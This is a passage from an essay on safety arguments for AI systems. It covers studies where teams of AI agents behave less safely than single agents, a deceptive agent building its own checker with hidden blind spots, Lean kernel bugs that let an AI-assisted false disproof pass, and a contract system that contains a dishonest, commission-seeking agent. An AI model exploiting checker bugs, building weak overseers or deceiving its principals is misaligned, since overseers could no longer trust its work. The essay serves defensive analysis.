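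Even a declared connection can rest on an unstated assumption. Safety-critical systems often use a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors do the same calculation and shut down if their results differ. Engineers know that this fails if both processors make the same mistake. Rushby modelled the design and had a program search for other ways it could fail. One involved the part that delivers the input to both processors, which may be just a solder joint. One processor may read a weak voltage there as a 1 while the other reads it as a 0. If the two wrong inputs happen to produce the same output, the pair passes on a wrong answer even though both processors are working correctly. To prevent this, each processor can also pass along its input for comparison.

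Rushby observes that reasoning from parts to wholes succeeds "most of the time", and that when it fails, investigators generally find an interaction nobody expected. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies whole aircraft and engines, not components.

AI agents also find undeclared pathways. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found copies of one model using public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs. The runs were not isolated from each other, so it was a mistake to treat them as independent.

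### Teams of AI agents

Developers mostly train and test models one at a time, so it makes sense to test several well-behaved copies together. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this on 12 tasks and found that the teams behaved less ethically than single models. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why, using five Claude models from Anthropic.

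In their main task, the agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs \$4,000 and discharging one costs \$500. The agents are asked to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below \$1,000. They cannot do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, and treating even 27 of those and nobody else costs an average of \$1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measures which goal the agents sacrifice. Either a single agent does all the work, or a manager divides it into eight modules and gives each to a separate coder, all of them copies of the same model.

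With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A small gap on this task was no evidence of a small gap on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

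The researchers then changed how the team worked. In one version, a coder served as safety lead, who had to check the finished system and could edit any file. In another, the manager first wrote a document stating the safety requirements. The table shows each version's estimated average improvement in safety score over the plain team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
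| Single agent, no team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole did not reliably help either.

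Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice the harm, and to fix it when they did notice. The single agent's 24-point advantage shrank to 4 points once the analysis controlled for these three behaviours, so they account for 84% of it. On the news task they account for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours, so the 84% is based on correlation and could overstate their effect.

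*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares one agent serving every user with one agent per user, across 77 scenarios in which several users want something from a shared resource. In the hardest setting, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

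In another setting, agents fill a shared shopping cart or booking, and one user has a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as teams did. In the teams, the other agents had sent the request to the agent completing the order in 94–99% of cases, but it had reached that agent's working context before checkout in only 47–67%. The interface delivered messages without ensuring that the agent read them in time.

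Different remedies worked in different settings. For the computing budget, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent once they had a lead with instructions to rank jobs by value. For the shared cart, a lead made almost no difference. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders, 46% came out right with no change, 47% with a lead, and 73% when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. In a third setting, a fully booked clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

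### Did composition fail?

The composition rule is a theorem, so an experiment can't refute it, only show that somebody relied on it when its premises didn't hold. In the sepsis task, the coders' contracts didn't imply the 95% target, because eight guarantees of the form "this module does what the manager asked" don't guarantee anything about patients. An engineer who composed those contracts and checked whether the result refined the system's contract would have found the gap on paper. The safety lead closed the gap by giving one component a contract that mentioned the whole system.

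The single-agent results are also guarantees, established by testing. They assume that the model has the entire task and works alone, so they do not apply to a coder assigned one module out of eight. Its developers may even want it to keep to that module, since an agent that rewrites other people's work uninvited is dangerous in other ways.

This defence is a little too convenient. After any failure, somebody can add an assumption that excludes the failed case, and a guarantee repaired this way can never be wrong. The repair is useful only if people can state the new assumption in advance and make it true, and if the guarantee then holds again. On sepsis, the assumption that "one agent has the duty and the authority to test the whole" meets that standard fairly well. On the news task, a lead agent with the same duty and authority recovered only 1.5 points of a 12-point gap, so this was not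 the missing assumption there. Given the results from shared carts and computing budgets, a single assumption about the other agents a component works with is unlikely to cover every case.

Testing agents one at a time also cannot reveal everything about how they will behave as a group. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose which service to send a request to, and each agent's instructions included a random number. In one condition all nine members of a group saw the same number, and in the other they saw different ones. Across all the groups, the two conditions used exactly the same set of instructions. In two of the models, the agents chose each service almost equally often in both conditions, yet the groups' results differed markedly. To predict a group's results, someone who knew exactly how each agent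 responds to every instruction would still need to know which agents had received the same one.

For the company, this means that a miss rate applies to a checker in a particular role, with particular instructions and neighbours. If the company installs a second AI checker and tells each about the other, either one may start leaving difficult cases to the other. The old miss rates would then be out of date whether or not the two checkers make the same mistakes, so the company should test them together.

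### When a model helps to build its own overseer

Both studies of agent teams were slightly circular in how they assessed the agents. Srinivasan and colleagues had a Claude model read the Claude agents' transcripts and record who had tested what. Paliskara and colleagues used Claude models to judge whether agents had made false claims, and did not check those judgments against human ones. The effect on the findings is limited, because the main scores on sepsis, news and the shared resources came from program outputs and logs.

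Circular reasoning would do more damage in a safety case. Suppose the company's agent writes much of the checker's code and produces its test cases. The company concludes that the agent is safe to use from two claims, that the agent is safe if the checker works and that the checker works if the agent built it honestly. Both claims could be true even if the agent is dishonest and has built a checker that can't detect the agent's back doors, just as the copying programs can satisfy their guarantees without ever reaching 1.

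Mutual maintenance is different. If the checker and the agent are both known to be good at the start, the company could argue that the checker stays intact as long as the agent behaves, and that the agent's harmful changes stay out of the product as long as the checker is intact. These are safety properties, so induction over time steps applies to them, but it can't show that both were good at the start.

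A developer might hope to get that start from the previous generation of models. Overseer $n$ vets model $n$, which then helps build overseer $n+1$, which vets model $n+1$, and so on. Let $P_n$ be the claim that overseer $n$ meets its guarantee against model $n$. The argument requires $P_0$ and a proof that $P_n$ implies $P_{n+1}$ for every $n$.

Hardware designers have used this kind of induction. Abadi and Lamport describe a circuit that multiplies long numbers by combining four copies of a circuit for numbers half as long, each built the same way from smaller ones. One proof covers the step from any size to the next, because the construction is always the same and "multiplies correctly" has an exact meaning at every size.

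The same reasoning would be sound for AI models under three demanding conditions. People must establish $P_0$ with evidence that doesn't come from a model whose honesty is in question. Overseer $n+1$ must be finished before model $n+1$ can influence it, including through shared code, training data or any other undeclared route. And $P_n$ must be a claim about the present generation. "A later model will find the flaws in this overseer" doesn't qualify, because it is a liveness property and every generation could leave the work to the next.

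The hardest condition to meet is the step from $P_n$ to $P_{n+1}$. Overseer $n$'s guarantee covers the strategies open to model $n$. Model $n+1$ is more capable and has new strategies, which $P_n$ does not directly cover. Even if overseer $n$ has correctly found model $n$ to be honest, an honest model can build an inadequate overseer. The developer needs a further reason to think that honest work by model $n$ is good enough, and that reason may change with each new model, so without one proof for all generations the developer has to rely on a chain of separate arguments.

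The guarantee for such a chain weakens as the chain gets longer. If each step is correct with probability at least 99%, ten steps are all correct with probability at least 90%, but for a hundred steps the same calculation guarantees nothing. A single proof that a checker is sound would give a guarantee that does not weaken with the number of steps.

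## Checkers that accept only correct answers

A checker is sound if everything it accepts is correct. In symbols, for every answer $x$ that anyone could submit,

$$\text{accepts}(x) \Rightarrow \text{correct}(x).$$

A checker is complete if, conversely, it accepts every correct answer. Its accuracy on a set of answers is the share of its verdicts that are right. Suppose four checkers mark the same 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct, and each would treat all other answers as it treats these.

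| Checker | Sound? | Complete? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | No | Yes | 90% |
| Rejects everything | Yes | No | 10% |
| Accepts 500 of the correct answers and nothing else | Yes | No | 60% |
| Accepts all the correct answers and one wrong one | No | Yes | 99.9% |

The most accurate of these checkers is unsound, and even rare mistakes can matter a great deal when an AI supplies the answers. Suppose a conjecture is false, so no correct proof exists, and an AI tries ten million candidate proofs. A checker that wrongly accepts one bad proof in a million will accept about ten of them, all wrong, even though 99.9999% of its verdicts are right. A sound checker would accept none, however many the AI tried.

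A sound checker's contract makes no assumption about how a model behaves, so people can use the checker even on answers from a model that has learned to look for weaknesses in checkers.

The drawback of such a checker is that it needs an exact definition of "correct". Nobody has an exact definition of a harmless code change, so the company can't have a sound checker for harm in general. It could have one for narrower claims, such as that a rewritten function returns the same result as the old one for every input. The agent would have to attach a proof to each rewrite, and the checker would block even a good rewrite without one.

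### How Lean checks a proof

The best existing example of such a checker is the core of Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs that researchers used for the emergency brake. Lean is the most popular proof assistant (software of this kind) among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "$P$ and $Q$" is a pair $(p, q)$, in which $p$ proves $P$ and $q$ proves $Q$. A proof of "if $P$ and $Q$, then $Q$ and $P$" is a function that takes such a pair and returns $(q, p)$. A program checks this proof by working out whether the returned pair has the type "$Q$ and $P$". If the function returned $(p, q)$ instead, the types wouldn't match and the program would reject the proof.

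Large proofs go through the same check, in several stages:

1. Somebody writes the statement in Lean.
2. The prover, which may be a person or an AI, writes a script of high-level instructions, such as "use induction on $n$". A large program called the elaborator turns the script into a proof term, a complete object like the swapping function but often enormous.
3. A smaller program, the kernel, works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement.
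4. Lean lists the axioms that the proof uses. The list exposes any use of "sorry", a placeholder that lets people compile unfinished proofs.
5. Lean exports the raw proof to a file, and other kernels check it again from the beginning. A tool called comparator confirms that the proved theorem is the one people asked for.

Neither the prover nor the elaborator needs to be trustworthy, because if either makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the resulting term. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, describes the elaborator as "untrusted by design". The kernel is a trusted component, and so is whatever confirms that the formal statement means what its readers think it means, since the kernel can't check that.

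Anyone can write another kernel. Chris Bailey wrote the main independent one, nanoda, in the programming language Rust. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* lists the results of a shared test suite for kiota, a newer kernel also written in Rust. Kiota gave no wrong verdicts, but it failed to give any verdict on five tests, including a large proof about the equations of fluid flow. A missing verdict is a failure of completeness, which wastes time but doesn't let a false theorem through.

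All these kernels would be useless if Lean's rules allowed a contradiction. Logicians have shown that the rules are consistent if and only if standard set theory is consistent with an added axiom that there are infinitely many very large sets of a certain kind. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove the stronger result that any formula in a broad language of arithmetic is provable in that extended set theory if and only if it is provable in Lean. The rules therefore have about as good a foundation as mathematics can offer, although a kernel may still implement them incorrectly.

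### What Lean accepted in 2026

Until recently, people had to translate proofs into this form by hand. For the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres in three dimensions, Hales's own subject, this took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines. Hales also lists proofs from 2026 about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, and about fluids whose speed becomes infinite under an outside force.

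OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, around 45% of them with Lean code. It soon withdrew three because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. This is only weak evidence that the code helped, because even if it made no difference, there would be about a one in six chance that all three withdrawn papers lacked it.

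A better demonstration came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and would take 197 days to read at one line a second without a break, but the Lean community certified it the next day.

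The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains the grounds for accepting the proof. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already examined it. Dozens of people compiled the proof and obtained the same export file. Two independent tools confirmed that the proof was of Mathlib's statement, and Lean's official kernel and several other kernels accepted it.

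*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof has 175,187 modules, that its main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, and that nanoda checked the whole export in less than 28 minutes. These checks did not require anyone to judge whether Claude was honest or Alpöge was careful.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

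Four months earlier, the same method had accepted something false. The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and no one has found an exception despite extensive testing.

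On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with the help of an AI, that turned out to be invalid. It contained no placeholders, and Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it because of two unrelated bugs.

De Moura's postmortem explains both. Lean lets users define new kinds of data, including kinds built inside other kinds. The official kernel converted some of these definitions into a simpler form before checking them. The simpler form omitted parts of the original, so the kernel never checked those parts, and a meaningless expression there could lead it to accept a contradiction. nanoda did check those parts, but its older version failed to verify a name in another sort of expression. The disproof took an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted and put it in a part the official kernel didn't check.

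On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that no valid argument can prove, and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later and released it the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before the Lean report. An up-to-date nanoda would therefore have rejected the disproof.

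According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs.

Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts one proof of False can accept a proof of any statement, and someone who knew about the bug could have "proved" anything in an afternoon. The bug still barely affected the kernel's accuracy, because Lean's ordinary front end catches the meaningless expression. Users could reach the bug only through metaprogramming, in which their own program passes definitions straight to the kernel, so an honest mathematician might have worked for years without encountering it.

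The kernel's guarantee was supposed to hold for any definitions it received, but in practice it held only if the front end had already checked them. Some people therefore proposed restricting metaprogramming to ensure that those checks always happened. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker has other ways around the front end. According to the postmortem, "Soundness cannot depend on an untrusted component refusing to build a bad term." The company's agent would also control its own front end, so the company should want a checker whose guarantee holds for any input.

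A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author, Mario Carneiro, had copied that part of the design. He is writing the kernel alongside a proof that it follows Lean's rules, but the proof did not yet cover the faulty part. De Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the bug.

### Other bugs

The Collatz bug was one of several. A few days before the disproof appeared, Lean's developers had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting that bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect the recommended way of checking suspicious proofs, which uses comparator.

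The Collatz bug was worse because it affected comparator, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges. Users who followed the official advice but did not run a second kernel were exposed to it.

After the incident, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and Lean's developers fixed six more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes three of them as soundness bugs, one of which affected users of comparator, and a fourth as a possible soundness issue. Including the two July bugs, five soundness bugs and a possible sixth were repaired in less than three weeks. The earlier lack of reports was evidently poor evidence that the kernel had no bugs.

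Other proof assistants have similar problems. Claude helped people find seven kernel bugs in Rocq, an older system formerly called Coq. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, writes that people have found soundness bugs in it too.

Code outside the kernel can also make a false theorem look proved. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) showed Lean marking a short, nonsensical proof as checked. Trail of Bits, a security company, had found the flaw in a text-handling function while using GPT-5.6 to review code. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

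Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with that version, so a tick on the screen would have been weak evidence for the Riemann hypothesis. But the certification didn't depend on a tick. nanoda, which is written in Rust and doesn't run Lean's text function, checked the exported proof independently.

### Smaller kernels and verified kernels

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that Lean's designers invited this kind of bug by making the kernel do too much. In Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants, the kernel contains only a few basic principles. Developers derive complicated data types and recursive functions from those principles, so a mistake in the derivation can't produce a contradiction. Paulson compares this work to breaking rocks but recommends it to anyone whose main concern is soundness. The bug supports this view, since it was in the sort of code Paulson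 would keep out of a kernel.

Paulson is also sceptical of checking exported proofs with a second kernel. The exports use a lot of memory, and Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had found a soundness error that the main kernel had missed.

Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further mistakes found with OpenAI's help. This answers only half of the objection. As the company would want, nanoda would have stopped anyone who tried to exploit those mistakes. But an AI found them by searching the code, and no disagreement between kernels had revealed them before then.

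Lean's developers have since concentrated on verified kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of its own consistency. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation that makes them all true. No model can make False true, so an omission like the one behind the Collatz incident would have left a gap in the proof. con-leche is fast enough for routine use, checking all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

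A correct algorithm can still fail if the compiler turns it into faulty machine code. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, called con-ron, refines the original checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to appear in the Rust compiler too. Since October, one command has rechecked a proof with the official kernel and four others, inside a sandbox that limits what the submitted code can do to the machine.

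Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, under Breitner's heavy supervision. Lean's official kernel, which had just had soundness bugs of its own, checked that proof. A month later, con-leche was among the kernels that accepted Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in checks that Sutherland ran with Claude Code. If con-leche had been the only checker, the only check on Claude's proof would have been a program Claude wrote. But the official kernel and Bailey's nanoda also accepted the proof, and neither depends on con-leche being consistent.

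### How far to rely on a sound checker

Xena recommends a series of tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. The post rejects two extreme reactions to the year's events. Some people conclude that anything with Lean code must be correct, and others that they can learn very little from a kernel with a soundness bug when AIs try to cheat.

The incident gives no reason to doubt that soundness is the right property to want. Lean's rules did not allow the Collatz disproof, so a sound kernel would have rejected it, but this kernel didn't implement the rules correctly. Because the guarantee was exact, Gopinathan needed only one short example to show that the kernel violated it, and the developers could find the missing check and add it. They also put the exploit into the shared test suite, so developers of other kernels can test against it. Developers can't repair a learned judge this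 way, because they can't trace a neural network's wrong verdict to a missing line of code.

But a safety argument relies on the program actually running. If the company had written "the kernel is sound" in its safety case in July, the claim would have been false, even with an outdated nanoda as a second check. An average-case test would have missed the bug because honest proofs didn't trigger it. Finding it took a strong search, and a capable agent with a reason to deceive the company could carry out the same kind of search.

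The quick repair is less reassuring than it seems. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report, but the report came three days after Kumar openly published the disproof. People also scrutinize claims to have settled famous problems. If an agent used the same bug to "prove" that one rewritten function among thousands behaved like the old one, nobody might examine the proof, and the bug would then go unreported.

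On balance, the evidence since July favours continuing to rely on such checkers. A kernel is small enough for defenders to search for bugs with the same models an attacker would use, and each bug they fix is removed permanently. If several up-to-date kernels check the same proof, an attacker needs a single proof that fools all of them. The verified kernels also rule out mistakes in the checking algorithm. They still depend on the compiler being correct and set theory being consistent, but these assumptions are much easier to defend than the assumption that an agent has good intentions.

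The protection from checking proofs with several kernels could weaken as proofs grow. One Lean repository already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura reports proposals for libraries of over a billion. The current way of running external kernels won't work at that size, so using several may take a lot of computation just when AIs are writing most of the proofs.

The company should therefore record the exact versions of the kernels it uses and keep every proof it accepts. When someone finds a bug in a kernel, the company can recheck the old proofs with the repaired version and find any that no longer pass. For a theorem, this is nearly as good as catching the error at the start, because mathematicians can withdraw the result. It helps less with a code change, because the change has been running in the product since its proof was accepted, and rejecting the proof later doesn't undo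 the effects.

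## From a correct check to a safe result in the world

Even a checker with no bugs can confirm only facts about programs, while the company cares about what happens to its customers. Suppose the company sells payroll software, and its agent rewrites the code that withholds income tax. The agent attaches a proof that, for every salary, the new code withholds exactly the amount in the program's tax table. The checker is sound and accepts the proof, so the claim is true. But if tax rates change in January and nobody updates the table, the software will withhold the wrong amount from the customers' employees.

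Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out the standard account of this gap in a 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. They separate the machine, which somebody is going to build, from the environment, the part of the world that the machine is supposed to affect. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines a requirement as a condition on the environment. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement, one that a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about the environment. For the payroll software:

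- The requirement $R$ is that every employee has the right tax withheld.
- The specification $S$ is that the program withholds the amount in its table.
- The domain assumption $W$ is that the table matches the law.

$S$ doesn't imply $R$ by itself. The safety argument needs both:

$$S \wedge W \Rightarrow R$$

A proof of $S$ provides no evidence for $W$. If there is a 1% chance that the code departs from the table and a 5% chance that the table departs from the law, the chance of withholding the wrong amount is at most 6%. A perfect checker only reduces that bound to 5%.

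### Proof-Carrying Contracts

Domain assumptions are most dangerous when the agent can affect them. If the company's agent can edit the tax table, a safety argument that relies on the table also relies on the agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system whose safety argument doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour.

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which works for the agency. The two sides sign a contract in a formal language, with three clauses that must hold at every instant:

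- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel that the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

A program called the Airlock holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros. The agent runs in a sandbox and can act only by asking the Airlock to run a tool, such as one that books a hotel. With each request, the agent must supply a proof in Lean that the clauses will hold throughout the call. The Airlock computes the statement the agent must prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. If the proof checker accepts the proof, the Airlock runs the tool. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message.

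To form the statement, the Airlock uses a model of each tool, written $D$. It lists every state that a call could lead to, including the states halfway through. Let $C(s)$ mean that state $s$ satisfies the clauses. For a call with input $i$ by an agent that sees $v$, the agent has to prove that every state $s$ with $\text{View}(s) = v$ and $C(s)$ satisfies

$$\exists s'\, D(i,s,s') \quad \text{and} \quad \forall s'\,\big(D(i,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\big).$$

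In words, the call must be safe whatever the tool does and whatever the state of anything the agent can't see. The part with $\exists$ rejects calls that the model doesn't cover. Without it, such a call would pass automatically, much as a component satisfies any contract whose assumption can never be met. The full version also allows for changes that happen while the agent prepares its proof.

Ciliberto and colleagues follow a dishonest agent through the job. The agency gets a commission from the Hotel Belvedere, so the agent tries to book it for 260 euros. The hotel has no rating yet, so the statement is false and no proof of it exists. The agent asks for a rating from an AI model that both sides chose in advance and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It then tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books a night there for 900 euros. It could now prove that a further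 booking capped at 1,100 euros is safe, but not one capped at 1,101.

Next, the agent reads an email, supposedly from the visa office, that asks for the passport. It tries to send it, but the address isn't the consulate's, so it can't supply a proof. It also tries to collect the 300 euros before the visa has arrived, and fails. Once the visa and all three nights are confirmed, the agent proves that the job is complete and the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family's permission. All of this works without the Airlock detecting the commission or the fraudulent email.

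A more common safeguard is a list of rules about which calls an agent may make. Whoever writes the rules must foresee every situation in which a permitted call could do harm. Here the parties instead state what must stay true, and the agent can choose any hotels, amounts and booking order that it can prove safe.

### Why the theorem covers every agent

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the protections hold in the world at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, for every agent and every sequence of requests and proofs. The proof is by induction, like the one for the two programs that kept their variables at 0. The Airlock starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and every later operation begins in such a state and passes only through such states.

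None of the assumptions concerns the agent's goals or reasoning. A sound checker accepts only true statements, whoever wrote the proofs. Isolation covers everything else the agent might do, because the agent can't influence a tool once it starts running. Anything that happens during the call could therefore also have happened with the agent switched off, so an engineer can study the tools once, with no agent present, and apply the results to every agent.

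The theorem covers all agents, but the evidence for isolation may not. A sandbox that has contained today's agent for a year might not contain next year's, which may be better at finding flaws in sandboxes. The company would still be better off arguing about a sandbox than about an agent's intentions, but it should not expect to settle that argument permanently.

### What the travel contract still assumes

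One assumption is that the checker is correct, and the previous section described bugs in real checkers. The other assumptions connect the contract's records to the family's actual trip.

The models of the tools have to match how the tools behave. The Airlock can keep recorded spending below 2,000 euros, but actual spending stays below that only if the payment service keeps to the cap on each payment. The tool has to record each payment instruction before sending it, because the service may charge the account as soon as the instruction arrives. If the tool waited for a reply before recording the instruction and the connection failed, the family could pay for something that appears in no record. The parties also need to agree on what a record means. A record that the hotel confirmed a room on Monday doesn't show that the family still has one, because the hotel could cancel on Tuesday.

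Isolation has to cover information as well as actions. In the example, the passport's contents never reach the agent. But if the agent's model runs on an outside company's servers, that company receives everything the agent does see, even if every tool call has a valid proof.

The clauses have to express what the parties meant. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates and destinations match. Their own example has a similar gap, because its goal, as written in symbols, requires only some booked hotel on each of the three nights. Three good hotels in three different cities would satisfy it. An agent that earns commission has a reason to look for gaps like this. The researchers suggest using AI "formalizers" to search for trips that satisfy the clauses but nobody would want, and to show them to the parties before they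 sign.

Finally, the contract accepts the verdict of an appointed expert, here an AI model, as true. No formula defines a good hotel, so the contract requires only that the model gave the hotel at least 7. Recording the model's first answer stops the agent from asking again until it gets a better one, but a hotel could still write its description to raise its score. The proof would then be valid even though the family got a bad hotel, because part of the guarantee depends on a learned judge that people can manipulate.

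The parties can record who is responsible for each assumption. For example, the payment service might promise to respect the caps, while the family accepts the risk that the clauses left something out. This makes the contract's safety case much easier to examine than an argument that the agent is well behaved. No one yet knows whether the system is practical. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, but they have proposed, not run, an evaluation of whether agents can find the proofs in time and still finish useful work.

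### Bugs outside the proof

Bugs in verified software do turn up where this analysis predicts. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved much of it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer had Claude attack the library in 2026. The programmer first deleted the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up looking for bugs. Claude used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs outside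 it.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers. No theorems have been proved about that part. The header of a 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes. The program tried to allocate that much memory without checking the size, and crashed. The standard unzip program first compares the size in the header with the real one.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24 + n$ bytes. Computers usually store such numbers in 64 bits, so they wrap around to 0 at $2^{64}$. If a file's stated size was $2^{64} - 1$ bytes, the runtime reserved only 23, and data from the file could overwrite whatever came next in memory. This affected every version of Lean at the time.

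The header code had no specification, so there was nothing to prove about it. The runtime bug exposed a false domain assumption in the proofs, that a program gets the memory it requests. The round-trip theorem couldn't have ruled out either attack, because it covers only files that lean-zip compressed, and an attacker can write a file by hand.

kirancodes.me compares this with a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler. The researchers found no bugs in its verified optimisation passes but did find some in its unverified front end. Symbolic Software (2026) criticises the developer of a verified cryptography library in which a bug in an internal dependency led to wrong outputs. The developer described the bug as belonging to the dependency. That was accurate, but users had installed the whole library and got corrupted results.

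The lean-zip results are encouraging for a company choosing what to verify. The verified code survived an attack that, within a weekend, found a serious bug in the runtime underneath it. The results also show that an attacker would look next at the runtime.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

One way to assume less is to prove things about the compiled program, the instructions that the processor runs, so that a bug in the compiler can't invalidate the proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude did this for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

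The project took its specifications from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass arbitrary data to a library and check whether it crashes. Fuzzing can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, since there are more than $10^{2400}$ inputs of just one kilobyte. Claude turned the tests into theorems about all inputs up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for 239 of these tests, the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

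*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. While writing them, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML-parsing library libexpat.

This is a lot of verification, but the guarantee has limits. It covers crashes and failed assertions but not wrong answers, so an image library that turned every picture into a blank square could satisfy it. It covers only the functions that the tests call, and an application may call others. It also holds for a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple instruction set. Most of the libraries' users run them on other processors, which run different compiled code.

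*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes work on the x86 processors found in most servers, which are harder to model. The result covers one whole program running under Linux, and Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes this approach but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem. The models of the processor and of Linux are large, and people still have to confirm that they match the real systems.

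For the code checker, proofs that code won't crash would be useful evidence against one class of harmful change, but they wouldn't help rule out a back door, which can run without crashing.

### When the theorem isn't the one people meant

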